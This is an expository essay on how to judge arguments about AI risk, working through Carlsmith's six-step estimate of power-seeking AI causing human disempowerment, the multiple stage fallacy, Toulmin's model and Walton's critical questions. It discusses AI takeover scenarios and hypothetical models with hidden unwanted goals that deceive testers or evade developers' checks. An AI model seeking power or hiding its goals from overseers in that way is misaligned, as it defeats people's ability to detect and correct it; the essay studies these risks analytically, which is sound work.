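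All this assumes that credences should obey the laws of probability. People's actual credences are rarely precise enough to express as decimals, but Edgington defends using numbers as a useful idealisation whose results should not depend on small differences.

### What a linking premise does to the numbers

Adams's bound also shows how much a linking premise contributes. Take the evolution argument with the stronger conclusion, that training will produce AIs that do not pursue what their developers trained them for. Suppose, for illustration, that someone thinks steps 1 to 3 have a 0.9 probability of all being true, and that the conclusion has a 0.6 probability if they are. The argument is invalid, but this person can already calculate that the steps and the conclusion are all true with a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so the conclusion must be at least that probable.

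The linking premise is false only if the steps are true and the conclusion is false, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The linking premise therefore has a probability of 0.64. The improbabilities of the two premises, 0.1 and 0.36, add up to 0.46, so making the argument valid by adding the linking premise leaves the floor at 0.54.

This happens whatever numbers we choose. If A stands for the original premises and C for the conclusion, the floor is

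Pr(A) + Pr(if A then C) − 1 = Pr(A) − Pr(A and not C) = Pr(A and C).

The linking premise can also look much better than the inference it replaces. Suppose the person's credence that steps 1 to 3 are all true is only 0.1, and their credence in the conclusion if those steps are true is 0.6. The linking premise then has a probability of 0.96, mostly because its "if" part is probably false, but the floor on the conclusion's probability is only 0.06. Someone can therefore agree that the linking premise is very likely true while conceding almost nothing about evolution and AI.

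The paper *Uncertain Inferences and Uncertain Conclusions* accepts that people can in principle make an argument valid by moving all of its uncertainty into the premises, but objects that they don't argue this way. Judging by the arithmetic, doing so wouldn't help them much either, unless they can investigate the new premise separately.

### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, divides one worry about AI into six claims about the period up to 2070. The claims concern systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, and that make plans with a good understanding of what power would do for them. Carlsmith gives each claim a probability, assuming that the earlier ones are true.

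| Claim | Probability, given the claims above | Probability that all claims so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
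| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability is conditional on the earlier claims being true, so multiplying them does not assume that the claims are independent. The product, about 5%, is Carlsmith's probability that all six claims are true.

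The steps can be recast as a valid argument with if-then premises, such as "If claims 1 to 4 are true, humanity will permanently lose power." Carlsmith gave claim 5 only 40%, but his figures make this premise about 92% probable because claims 1 to 4 will probably not all be true. The corresponding premises for claims 4 and 6 would be about 93% and 99.7% probable. Adams's bound then gives a floor of 5.1% for the conclusion's probability, the same as the product of Carlsmith's original figures. Readers who saw only the premises might expect a much higher number.

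Carlsmith called his estimate highly unstable. His central figure varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind, and using low or high values for every claim gave a range from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he gave no new figures for the individual claims. Both estimates predate ChatGPT and are best read as a record of what one well-informed person thought at the time. Carlsmith encouraged readers with different forecasts of AI progress to substitute their own. Someone who now considers claim 1 certain but keeps his other figures gets an overall estimate of 7.9%.

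The product of Carlsmith's credences, 5%, is also a lower bound on the probability he should give to this kind of catastrophe, because AI could cause one even if some of the six claims are false. Carlsmith mentions that people might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity without strong incentives, or deploy them even though they do not look attractive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. The 5% is not his estimate of the total risk from AI, because he left out scenarios that do not centre on AIs seeking power, such as people using AI to seize power for themselves. Someone who thinks his credences are too high can consistently give a probability below 5%.

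### Catastrophe or safety as the conjunction

The same arithmetic can support an optimistic or a pessimistic conclusion. Suppose that six events would together cause a catastrophe, and that each has a probability of 0.8 given the ones before it. The probability of all six is about 0.26, which an optimist might present as the risk. A pessimist could instead list six safeguards that would together keep everyone safe, again with a probability of 0.8 each. The probability of safety then appears to be about 0.26, and the risk about 0.74.

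These figures contradict each other if they are estimates of the probabilities of catastrophe and safety, but not if they are lower bounds. Catastrophe and safety could each have a probability of at least 0.26. The remaining 0.48 would belong to futures in which at least one event on each list fails to happen. Neither list determines how those futures turn out, and much of the disagreement may be about them.

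In the 2025 dispute over MacAskill's review, one critic treated safety as a conjunction. The critic thought MacAskill's optimism depended on several claims all being true, including that researchers can solve the problem with the help of AI assistants, that they will have enough time, and that even the least careful companies will behave responsibly or be stopped. The critic thought it hard to be more than 90% confident in "the whole conjunction", and inferred that the chance of ruin was at least 10%.

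That inference needs the further assumption that ruin follows if any of the claims is false. The critic believed MacAskill's own account implied this. If only half of the cases where a claim is false ended in ruin, the same 90% would be compatible with a 5% risk.

MacAskill replied that he did not hold several of the views attributed to him and had not been arguing against a 10% chance of ruin. He described the risk of an AI takeover as high but not extremely high, for example between 1% and 40%, and said he had put it at 1–10% in an interview. A 10% risk would therefore be within his range and would do little to support the book's claim that catastrophe is close to certain.

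### The objection to long chains

The critic added that the point was not that five claims are unlikely to all be true, since arguing that would be the "multiple stage fallacy". Yudkowsky named the fallacy in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His main example is Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to pass and gave him a 50% chance at each. Trump had passed four of them when Yudkowsky was writing. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put the chance at 74%, and Trump went on to win the nomination.

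Yudkowsky identifies three sources of error:

- People fail to adjust the later probabilities enough. Anyone who had actually seen Trump win four stages would have changed their mind about his candidacy in general, and it is hard to do this in advance for a success one does not expect.
- They overlook other routes to the outcome, so that not every listed stage is necessary.
- They prefer middling probabilities and avoid figures like 95%, so adding stages can make almost anything look unlikely. A motivated sceptic will be tempted to add more.

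The first of these could make a large difference to Carlsmith's result. If claims 1 to 4 have come true, people have already failed to respond adequately to earlier warnings, which is a reason to expect them to fail again. Suppose someone took this fully into account and raised the figures for claims 3, 4 and 5 from 40%, 65% and 40% to 60%, 80% and 60%. None of these changes is dramatic, but the product rises from 5% to 14%.

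Carlsmith discusses all three problems. He replies that using very few premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how many things have to happen, and that a bias in one method does not show that another is better. Some outcomes do require many conditions. He also tried a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. The match is weak evidence that the number of premises made no difference, because he had already settled on his answer, deliberately kept his figures consistent and, as he admits, had become used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

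Commenters on Yudkowsky's post objected to the word "fallacy". One asked whether the mistake was dividing a forecast into stages or doing so badly. Another relayed a participant's recollection that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, used the method all the time. That is only an anecdote, but the commenters are right about the logic. The probability that several claims are all true equals the product of their probabilities if each probability is estimated assuming the earlier claims are true. A critic of a long chain therefore has to identify which probability is wrong or which other route to the outcome is missing.

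Long lists can also mislead by making a conclusion seem too likely, as the forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* suggests. If someone lists ten independent routes to disaster and gives each a 10% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 65%. Some of those routes may deserve only 1%, but people who dislike extreme figures will hesitate to go that low.

### Eva and Hartmann on the value of validity

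Adams's bound relates a person's credences at a single time. Eva and Hartmann (2018), in *Bayesian Argumentation and the Value of Logical Validity*, ask instead what happens when the person learns something that makes the premises more probable. They treat arguing as a way of teaching people the premises, and judge an argument's strength by how much this raises the probability of its conclusion.

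One of their theorems says that if the premises of a valid argument become jointly more probable, its conclusion cannot become less probable. The theorem assumes that the new evidence affects the conclusion only by way of the premises. Let g be the new probability that all the premises are true, s the probability of the conclusion if they are, and r its probability if at least one of them is false. The new probability of the conclusion is then

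s × g + r × (1 − g).

If an argument is valid, the conclusion has probability s = 1 given that all the premises are true, so raising the probability g that they are all true cannot lower the conclusion's overall probability. If the argument is invalid, s may be smaller than r, the conclusion's probability given that at least one premise is false, and then evidence for the premises is evidence against the conclusion.

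Invalid arguments whose conclusion implies all their premises are an exception. Their conclusion cannot be true if any premise is false, so r is 0 and, as with valid arguments, raising g cannot lower the total. These invalid arguments are therefore also reliable in Eva and Hartmann's sense. Scientists argue this way when they support a theory by confirming its predictions.

With other invalid arguments, becoming more confident in the premises can raise or lower confidence in the conclusion. One example is "If a model has unwanted goals, it will fail this test; it failed; so it has unwanted goals." Suppose an engineer starts with a credence of 0.5 that a model has unwanted goals, and thinks it has a 60% chance of failing the test if it has them and a 40% chance if it doesn't. The engineer then becomes certain that every model with unwanted goals fails the test, and hears a rumour that raises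 the probability that this one failed from 0.5 to 0.6. By Eva and Hartmann's method, the credence in unwanted goals falls to 0.36, because the engineer has ruled out the possibility that the model has unwanted goals and passes, and the rumour is too weak to offset this. If the engineer instead becomes certain that the model failed, the credence rises to 0.6.

Becoming more confident in the premises of a valid argument can make its conclusion less probable, which matters for arguments about AI. Eva and Hartmann treat learning "if A, then B" as raising the probability of B given A. If that probability rises to 1 and A also becomes more probable, modus ponens always makes B more probable. If it rises but stays below 1, B can become less probable even when the person becomes certain of A.

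For example, suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a company will test its model for a year before release. They put the chance of a serious flaw at 20% if it does and 80% if it doesn't, or 74% overall. They then learn that the company did test for a year, but that such testing is less effective than they thought, so they raise the chance of a flaw after a year's testing from 20% to 30%. The argument "If the company tests for a year, the model will have a serious flaw; it tested for a year; so the model has one" is valid. Both premises have gained support in Eva and Hartmann's sense, yet the probability of the conclusion has dropped from 74% to 30%.

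This is the normal case for arguments about AI, because the link is usually their most doubtful part. Eva and Hartmann do recover a guarantee for modus ponens when the link becomes more probable and the probability of the other premise stays the same. So new evidence that selection tends to produce unwanted goals would support the evolution argument's conclusion, as long as it left people's confidence in steps 1 to 3 unchanged. For valid arguments with conditional premises in general, they offer only conjectures.

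### Valid but weak, invalid but strong

A valid argument can be unpersuasive. Tod (2026), in *Defending Classical Logic against Bayesian Measures of Argument Strength*, gives the example "Lia is smart, so Lia is smart," which is valid but would not persuade anyone who doubted the conclusion. Adams's bound also gives no reason to raise the conclusion's probability, since the minimum it sets is the probability of the premise, which is the same sentence. Tod holds that an argument can be strong in several respects, including persuasiveness, and that classical logic successfully measures one of them, namely whether true premises guarantee a true conclusion.

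The opposite mistake is to assume that an invalid argument is weak. If the premises of an invalid argument are 95% likely to all be true, and the conclusion is 95% likely when they are, then the conclusion is at least 90% likely. By contrast, a valid argument with five essential premises, each 80% likely, guarantees no minimum probability above zero for its conclusion. The evolution argument is invalid, but its conclusion could still be 95% likely or 5% likely given steps 1 to 3.

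## Toulmin's model of an argument

Given steps 1 to 3, the evolution argument's conclusion could be 95% or 5% likely, depending on how good a guide natural selection is to AI training. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin treated the reason for trusting such a guide as a separate part of an argument. Hitchcock and Verheij (2006) write in their *Introduction* to a book of essays on his model that other philosophers were hostile to it at first, while specialists in law, psychology and speech communication adopted it. Researchers in artificial intelligence and safety engineering later adapted it.

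### Why Toulmin rejected validity as the general standard

Toulmin wrote the book to oppose the assumption that any significant argument can take the form of a strict proof. *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (Verheij, 2009) explains his reasons with one of his examples: Jack's sisters are all red-haired, and Anne is one of them, so her hair must be red. Toulmin accepted that this argument is valid, but asked what evidence supports the premise that all the sisters are red-haired. If the speaker can see every sister, that evidence already includes the colour of Anne's hair, and the conclusion only repeats it. Toulmin called such arguments analytic. More often, the speaker saw the sisters some time ago, and Anne may have dyed her hair since. The conclusion then goes beyond the evidence, and Toulmin called such arguments substantial.

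People usually argue to settle something they are unsure of by relating it to things they are surer of. Toulmin therefore doubted that any practical argument was truly analytic. He thought mathematical proofs were about the least representative model logicians could have chosen, and preferred to model logic on the law, where one side presents a case and the other looks for exceptions.

Toulmin also pointed out that standards for what is possible vary. Supposing that President Dwight Eisenhower would play tennis for the US in the Davis Cup involved no contradiction, but nobody would have called him a possible member of the team. A validity check uses the mathematician's standard, which counts anything free of contradiction as possible, so any coherent story in which developers correct an AI's unwanted goals is enough to show that the evolution argument is invalid. By the everyday standard,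 a critic would also have to show that the story should be taken seriously as a possibility.

### The six parts

In Toulmin's best-known example, someone claims that Harry is a British subject. Asked "What have you got to go on?", the speaker gives the data, which is that Harry was born in Bermuda. Asked "How do you get there?", the speaker gives the warrant, a general rule that licenses the step from data to claim. Here the rule is that a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. Because the rule only holds generally, the claim needs a qualifier, here "presumably", to show how strongly the data support it. If someone doubts the rule, the speaker can cite the nationality laws behind it, which are the backing. The rebuttal lists exceptions, such as that both Harry's parents were aliens or that he has become a naturalised American.

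Toulmin's "rebuttal" is broader than Pollock's rebutting defeater because it also includes undercutting defeaters. Harry's American citizenship is a reason to think the claim false, but his parents' status only makes his birthplace poor evidence for it.

Ruling out an exception plays a different role in an argument from supplying data. Harry's birth in Bermuda creates a presumption that he is British. That his parents were not aliens rules out an exception that would defeat this presumption, but it could not create the presumption, since most people whose parents were not aliens in Bermuda have no connection with the place.

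The table lays out the evolution argument in this way, next to a reassuring argument based on the kind of record LeCun cited.

| Part | Evolution argument | Gradual-control argument |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Training shapes AIs by strengthening whatever internal workings score well | AI is a powerful new technology |
| Warrant | A process that selects for an outcome does not reliably produce minds that want that outcome | People generally bring powerful technologies under control gradually, as problems appear |
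| Backing | Selection for genetic fitness produced humans who want other things; simple urges evolve more easily than an understanding of fitness | Countermeasures followed past technological breakthroughs |
| Qualifier | Probably | Presumably |
| Claim | Training will produce AIs that do not pursue what their developers trained them for | People will bring AI under control |
| Rebuttal | Unless developers find and correct the unwanted goals, or the AI already understands the intended goal when training shapes what it wants | Unless nobody survives the first serious failure, or AI advances faster than people can respond |

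The facts about humans in steps 1 and 2 now serve as backing, and the CoinRun experiment could provide further backing from AI itself. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that some flaws are hard to spot or repair helps to rule out an exception, as the fact about Harry's parents does, but it gives no reason on its own to expect the flaws.

### Assessing the layout

A critic can ask whether the warrant has enough backing, whether the qualifier matches the warrant, and whether the speaker has ruled out the exceptions. *GroundWork* (2026), which describes a tool for people who reason together with AI, points out that this makes disagreement more specific. Someone can accept the evidence but question the warrant, or narrow the claim without rejecting the whole argument.

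The evolution argument's warrant has some backing, but less than the number of species on Earth might suggest. An animal like a squirrel could not have wanted genetic fitness, so the fact that it doesn't is weak evidence about minds that could want what they were selected for. The remaining backing comes from humans, a few experiments and the explanation of why simple urges come first.

The qualifier is a bigger problem. Even if selection does not reliably produce minds that want the selected outcome, it does not follow that training will probably fail to produce them. A lock that fails one night in ten is unreliable, but it will probably hold tonight. The argument needs either a stronger warrant, that such processes usually produce minds that want something else, or a weaker claim, that developers cannot count on training alone. That claim may be enough to justify caution, but it is much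 weaker than the book's "vanishingly unlikely".

More cases support the gradual-control argument, and its weakness is in the exceptions. One exception, raised by Yampolskiy, is a failure that allows no second chance, which the historical record cannot rule out.

Each argument's exceptions include something close to the other's claim. The evolution argument loses its force if people find and fix unwanted goals as problems appear, and the gradual-control argument loses its force if those goals stay hidden until it is too late. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether developers will notice unwanted goals in time.

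### Which field sets the standard?

Toulmin believed that the six parts of an argument were the same in every subject but that standards for backing depended on the field. He compared three warrants: that a whale will be a mammal, that a Bermudan will be a Briton, and that a Saudi Arabian will be a Muslim. Biologists would defend the first with a system of classification, lawyers would defend the second with statutes, and the third rests on statistics. Toulmin thought that people could discover such standards by studying how each field argues, and that the standards could improve over time. Blair concludes that the model therefore supplies as many alternatives to the deductive and inductive standards as there are fields, rather than a single one.

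No field has superintelligent AI to study. Evolutionary biologists can judge whether human appetites arose in the way Yudkowsky and Soares describe, but they have no special authority on whether the lesson applies to software. Machine-learning researchers can run experiments, but only on today's systems. Historians know how people responded to earlier technologies, but none of those technologies was more intelligent than the people who made it.

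One response is to argue explicitly for the choice of field. Hitchcock and Verheij describe how G. Thomas Goodnight proposed adding "legitimation inferences" to the model. These justify taking backing from one field over another when relevant considerations point in different directions. Anyone who relied on evolution would then have to give a reason for preferring it to machine-learning experiments, or for combining the two.

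James Freeman objects that it is unclear what counts as a field, and fears that if a field is just a community, its members can set whatever standards they like. In AI, for example, researchers who expect catastrophe and researchers who dismiss it could each approve their own warrants. Toulmin rejected relativism in a later book, and Bermejo-Luque defends him by arguing that fields contribute only a stock of accepted facts.

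Freeman proposes classifying warrants by how people can find out that they are reliable. *The Toulmin Model Today* (Hitchcock and Verheij, 2005) lists his four types as a priori, empirical, institutional and evaluative. The warrant about Harry is institutional because it depends on law. The one about selection is empirical, so evidence from both biology and machine learning counts. Freeman's classification is more useful for AI than looking for the right field, though it leaves open how anyone could test a warrant on systems that do not exist.

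### Hitchcock on hypothetical cases

The philosopher David Hitchcock offers part of an answer in *Material consequences and counter-factuals* (Hitchcock, 2013). For a generalisation to make a conclusion follow necessarily from the reasons given, he requires that it have no counterexamples among either actual or hypothetical cases. It must also be about something that the reasons and the conclusion have in common. The argument "Napoleon was short, because he ruled France and was exiled to Elba" shows why a true generalisation is not enough. If we accept the legend about his height, every ruler of France exiled to Elba was short, since there was only one. This generalisation meets the second requirement because it is about rulers, but it fails the first because Jacques Chirac, a later president, would not have been short if France had exiled him there.

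Another of his examples is closer to the problem with AI. Suppose that no gold bar will ever weigh more than 500 kilograms, because larger ones would cost too much. We still can't infer that a block weighs no more than that because it is a gold bar, since nothing about gold bars prevents a heavier one. By contrast, the density of gold determines what a cubic metre of it would weigh, even if nobody ever makes such a block.

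The evolution argument's warrant could be like either example. Selection may have failed to produce minds that want fitness only because, for almost all of its history, no animal could understand fitness. The warrant would then fit past cases but might fail for an AI that understands its developers' intentions. Or perhaps the cause is more general, and training tends to find a simple substitute before it finds the intended goal, whatever the system understands. Adding more species to the backing would not settle which explanation is right, but experiments that vary how well a system understands the goal during training could help.

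Hitchcock's requirement is too strict for rules that hold only generally, because a single hypothetical exception would disqualify them. Freeman's version allows exceptions by requiring only that the claim would be true in almost any situation, or any normal one, where the data were true. Someone using it would still have to decide whether building a superintelligence counts as a normal situation.

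### Objections to the model

People using the model struggle to tell its parts apart. James Voss used it to analyse experts' spoken solutions to open-ended problems. Hitchcock and Verheij report that he found few warrants and had difficulty distinguishing data from backing. James Klumpp, who teaches speech communication, says that students have great difficulty separating data from warrants.

The evolution argument could easily cause the same trouble. It can also be laid out with the facts about humans as the data, "What selection did to humans, training will do to AIs" as the warrant, and the similarity between the two processes as the backing. A critic who thinks that training differs from selection would then be challenging the backing, whereas in the table the same doubt might count as an exception or a challenge to the data. Klumpp's remedy is to treat "warrant" as a verb and ask how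 the data warrant the claim. This works if the parts are roles that statements play in an exchange. A critic can use either layout but should not switch halfway through.

Other critics say that a warrant is only a suppressed premise. Toulmin insisted that it was a licence to infer, not an extra piece of information. Lewis Carroll's story about Achilles and a tortoise gives some support to Toulmin's view. If a speaker adds "if the data are true, the claim is true" as a premise, the new argument still needs a step from its premises to its conclusion, and turning each such step into another premise would never end. Every argument must therefore use some rule that is not one of its premises. But that rule could be modus ponens, in which case the warrant about selection would be an ordinary premise.

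The objection is correct as a point of logic. In *Evaluating Arguments Based on Toulmin's Scheme*, Verheij (2005) translates data, claim, warrant and backing into a formal system and finds that they hardly depart from standard logic. A separate place for the warrant is still useful because it prompts people to state a general rule and say what supports it, which a premise that merely links the data to the claim does not. Bermejo-Luque's reading of Toulmin loses this advantage because she takes the warrant to be a conditional about the particular case. Her conditional says only that it is not the case that the data are true and the claim false, so it is true whenever the claim is true.

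The most serious complaint is that the model produces a layout but no verdict. *The Uses of Argument* has no procedure for evaluating an argument once someone has laid it out. Toulmin's later textbook with Richard Rieke and Allan Janik named eight merits, including relevant grounds, solid backing for the warrant and an explicit statement of the conclusion's strength, but did not elaborate. Hitchcock has four conditions for good reasoning:

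- The reasoner is justified in accepting the grounds.
- The reasoner is justified in accepting a general warrant.
- The information is adequate, given how hard it would be to get more and how much the question matters.
- The reasoner is justified in assuming that no exception applies.

These conditions concern what someone can reasonably accept at the time, so good reasoning may rely on a warrant that turns out to be wrong. They also require more investigation when the stakes are higher. Someone who uses the gradual-control argument to decide whether to release a powerful system would need to search harder for exceptions than someone who uses it in conversation.

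### Verheij's formal version

Verheij's system evaluates each statement as justified, defeated or unevaluated, meaning that nothing currently settles it either way. Let D be the data, W the warrant and C the claim together with its qualifier. The arrow means "if … then", but unlike the conditional of elementary logic, it is not automatically true when its "then" part is. The evolution argument starts with these assumptions:

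D, W, W → (D → C)

The warrant gives D → C, and D then gives C, so the claim is justified. Now let R be the exception that developers find and correct unwanted goals. If × means "it is defeated that", the exception works as follows:

R → ×(W → (D → C))

If R is only a possibility that someone has raised, nothing changes. If people accept R, the warrant no longer applies to this case, and C becomes unevaluated rather than defeated, because an AI could still end up with unwanted goals for some other reason. If R then loses its support, for example because the developers' tests miss hidden goals, C is justified again, which Verheij calls reinstatement.

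Verheij finds a real break with standard logic in exceptions of this kind, because adding an assumption can remove a conclusion. He also distinguishes five things that an objection can target: the data, the claim, the warrant, the step from data to claim, and the warrant's application to the case. The boundaries between them are not always sharp. He illustrates three of the five with Harry's American citizenship.

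The system does give verdicts, but only on the basis of what people have already accepted, so it cannot determine whether developers will find unwanted goals. Verheij also leaves the qualifier uninterpreted and treats "probably C" as a single statement, so the calculation would not show that the evolution argument's warrant is too weak for "probably".

### Do readers find the same parts?

If the model is to help people settle disagreements, they need to agree roughly on which part is which. Habernal and Gurevych (2016), in *Argumentation Mining in User-Generated Web Discourse*, tested this on online writing about six controversies in education, such as homeschooling and prayer in schools. They first tried Toulmin's original model on 40 texts, then dropped qualifiers, because writers did not state them, and warrants, because writers almost never did. Toulmin had expected this of warrants,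 writing that "data are appealed to explicitly, warrants implicitly". Since backing no longer had a warrant to support, the researchers redefined it as additional evidence for the whole argument. They also added refutation, a writer's answer to an objection.

Three trained annotators then marked up 351 texts, of which 340 were usable. The researchers measured agreement on the final batch of 96 comments and forum posts, eight blog posts and eight news articles. On their scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

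| Part | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Data (which they call premises) | 0.62 |
| Claim | 0.54 |
| Backing | 0.31 |
| Refutation | 0.17 |
| Rebuttal | 0.08 |
| All parts together | 0.48 |

Overall agreement among annotators was 0.60 for comments and forum posts but only 0.09 for blog posts and articles, which were about four times as long. The figure for longer texts comes from 16 documents, all about education. Even so, the results are discouraging for arguments about AI, which often appear in books and long essays and depend on warrants, qualifiers and exceptions. However, the annotators were labeling passages, and people who cannot agree on where a text states an exception might still agree on what the exceptions are.

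Supplying a missing warrant is also difficult. *WarrantScore* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Gupta and colleagues in which two experts judged whether warrants fully explained the link between a reason and a claim, were not trivial, and were necessary for the inference. The experts accepted 61.7% of the warrants written by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, but only 45.5% of those written by people. The more recent *Argument-Aware Semantic Alignment of Normative Texts* (2026) used a language model to put cybersecurity standards into Toulmin's form, but did not check the results against layouts made by people.

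Readers may not even agree on how many arguments there are. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which did not use Toulmin's parts, two annotators counted the arguments in 50 legal submissions. Their counts matched for only one submission, mainly because one annotator consistently combined points that the other counted as separate arguments. Two readers of Yudkowsky and Soares could likewise disagree about whether the squirrels, the sucralose and the flattering chatbots belong to one argument or three.

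## Argumentation schemes and critical questions

People who lay out an argument in Toulmin's form still have to think of the exceptions themselves. To make this easier, the philosopher Douglas Walton collected templates for common types of argument, which he called argumentation schemes. He gave each scheme a list of critical questions about the ways that type of argument usually goes wrong. Lumer (2022), in *An Epistemological Appraisal of Walton's Argument Schemes*, counts 60 main schemes and 44 variants in the collection Walton published with Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno in 2008.

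### How the method works

The scheme for expert opinion has two premises: someone is an expert in the field that a claim belongs to, and that person says the claim is true. The conclusion is that the claim is plausibly true. *Critical Questions in Computational Models of Legal Argument* (Walton and Gordon, 2005) uses the example of a medical examiner who testifies that tissue from a crime scene matches a suspect's DNA. A juror using Walton's method would go through four steps.

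1. Match the argument to a scheme. This takes some interpretation, because the examiner does not mention a field, and the relevant one could be medicine or forensic medicine.
2. If the premises are acceptable, accept the conclusion for the time being.
3. Ask the scheme's critical questions, such as how credible the examiner is as an expert.
4. If a question goes unanswered, stop relying on the argument. A satisfactory answer restores it.

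An unanswered critical question undercuts the argument without rebutting its conclusion. For example, the tissue may still match even if the examiner has no forensic experience.

In *Advances in the Theory of Argumentation Schemes and Critical Questions*, Godden and Walton (2007) base the critical questions on a general test for good arguments. In Govier's version, the premises must be acceptable, meaning reasonable to believe, and relevant to the conclusion. Together, they must also provide good grounds for accepting it. Irrelevant premises cannot provide good grounds, but acceptable and relevant ones can still be too weak. Each critical question applies the test to a typical weakness of one type of argument. The six questions for expert opinion follow.

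| Question | What it asks | What it mainly tests | Is asking enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | How credible is this person as an expert? | Grounds | Yes |
| Field | Is the person an expert in the field the claim belongs to? | Acceptability | Yes |
| Opinion | What did the person say that implies the claim? | Acceptability | Yes |
| Trustworthiness | Is the person honest and unbiased? | Grounds | No |
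| Consistency | Do other experts agree? | Grounds | No |
| Backup evidence | Does the person's opinion rest on evidence? | Grounds | Yes |

The last column follows Walton and Gordon. Anyone who appeals to an expert assumes that the expert is credible, works in the right field, made the statement and had evidence for it. A critic can challenge these assumptions just by asking about them, and the argument fails if the person making it doesn't answer. A critic who suggests that the expert is dishonest, or that other experts disagree, needs evidence, such as what the others said and how it conflicts with the expert's statement.

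The philosopher Robert Pinto doubted that merely asking a question does as much as this suggests, and Godden and Walton partly agree with him. Suppose someone defends a plan and a critic asks whether there are other ways to reach the goal. "None that I can think of" is a good enough answer unless the critic can name one. Godden and Walton conclude that people can ask the same question either to find out more or to make an objection, and that anyone making an objection has to support it.

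This division of labour makes sense for everyday plans, but less sense for powerful AI. If a critic asks whether a developer has considered every way a system could go wrong, the developer can honestly say that nobody can think of any others. The critic must then name one, but the failures that worry pessimists most may be ones nobody has thought of.

### Presumption and burden of proof

To presume something is to treat it as true until there is good enough reason to stop. Courts can presume that a person missing for a set number of years is dead, which lets the heirs settle the estate without a body. Walton and Gordon point out that legal theorists disagree about how much evidence is needed to defeat a presumption. In their main example, a man falls on a dark stairway and sues the owner of the building, who says she had posted him a letter about the broken lights. The law presumes that a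 properly addressed and stamped letter arrives. The man replies that he checks his post every day and never received it.

On the "bursting bubble" theory, his testimony is enough to defeat the presumption. On a rival theory, he has to show that the letter more likely than not failed to arrive. Walton and Gordon do not choose between these theories and suggest that different presumptions may need different standards.

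The choice could matter a great deal for AI. Suppose a regulator presumes that a model is safe once it has passed a standard set of tests, and an outside researcher then finds one case in which it deceived a tester. If the presumption bursts, the company has to make a fresh case for safety. Under the rival theory, the researcher has to show that the model is probably unsafe, which one case is unlikely to do. Both sides could agree on the evidence and how the argument works and still disagree about whether to release the model. The standard should depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be, which Walton's questions do not cover.

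Andreessen's demand for extraordinary proof that AI will destroy humanity gives pessimists the burden of proof and also makes that burden unusually heavy. Someone could accept the first choice and reject the second. Gordon developed a computer model of legal argument in which users can assign each issue its own standard of proof, from the slightest evidence to proof beyond reasonable doubt, and can argue about which standard applies.

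### Asking the experts about extinction

Arguments about AI risk often cite surveys of researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

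Someone might appeal to this survey by arguing that AI researchers are experts on AI and say that it could wipe out humanity, so it plausibly could. The opinion question is a good place to start, because people often overstate what the respondents said. Most of them thought extinction unlikely, so the survey supports the claim that the risk is worth taking seriously, but not a prediction that extinction will happen. The same caution applies to a one-sentence statement published in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Hundreds of researchers and executives agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but the statement gives no probability.

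The field question is harder to answer. A researcher who is good at training neural networks may have no special skill at forecasting their effects on civilisation. A defender of the argument can reply that nobody has a record of forecasting superintelligence and that people who build AI at least understand the technology. This reply gives a reason to listen to them, but not to rely on the exact figure.

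A critic who asks the consistency question normally needs evidence that experts disagree, and the survey provides it, since the respondents disagreed widely. The survey doesn't help with the question about backup evidence, because a probability doesn't show the reasoning behind it. A critic could also suggest that researchers exaggerate the dangers of AI to make their work seem important, but would need evidence of this.

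The critical questions omit two obvious concerns about the survey. The first is that only about 15% of the researchers invited took part, and those who did may have been unusually worried or unusually interested in the subject. The scheme is designed for one expert speaking about one claim, so it has no question about who chose not to answer. The second is that the answers are about three years old, and AI has changed a great deal since. The survey is good evidence that concern about extinction is common among AI researchers, but much weaker evidence of how likely extinction is.

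### Bad consequences and slippery slopes

In an argument from negative consequences, the arguer concludes that people should not take an action because it would plausibly have bad results. In the 2008 collection, Walton and his co-authors attach three critical questions to this scheme. How likely are the results? What evidence is there that they will follow? Are there opposite consequences to take into account?

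Yudkowsky and Soares argue this way when they conclude that nobody should build superintelligence because everyone would die. Andreessen uses the same scheme against them in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), arguing that slowing AI down would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. A critic of either argument would ask about opposite consequences, and could cite the other argument in answer.

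The scheme has no rule for weighing these consequences, so their likelihood becomes the main issue. If extinction were nearly certain, the medical benefits of superintelligence would hardly matter, because people would not live to enjoy them for long. If the probability of extinction were 5%, the comparison would also depend on how many people would die because of a delay and how much weight to give future generations. Andreessen also has to show that the particular slowdown proposed would cause deaths, since a ban on superintelligence alone might not affect most medical uses of AI.

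A slippery slope argument is a more elaborate version. The speaker concedes that a first step looks acceptable, but argues that people should not take it because it would plausibly lead to a second, and so on until something disastrous happens. The critical questions are which intermediate steps the speaker has described, which others are needed to reach the disaster, and which link is weakest.

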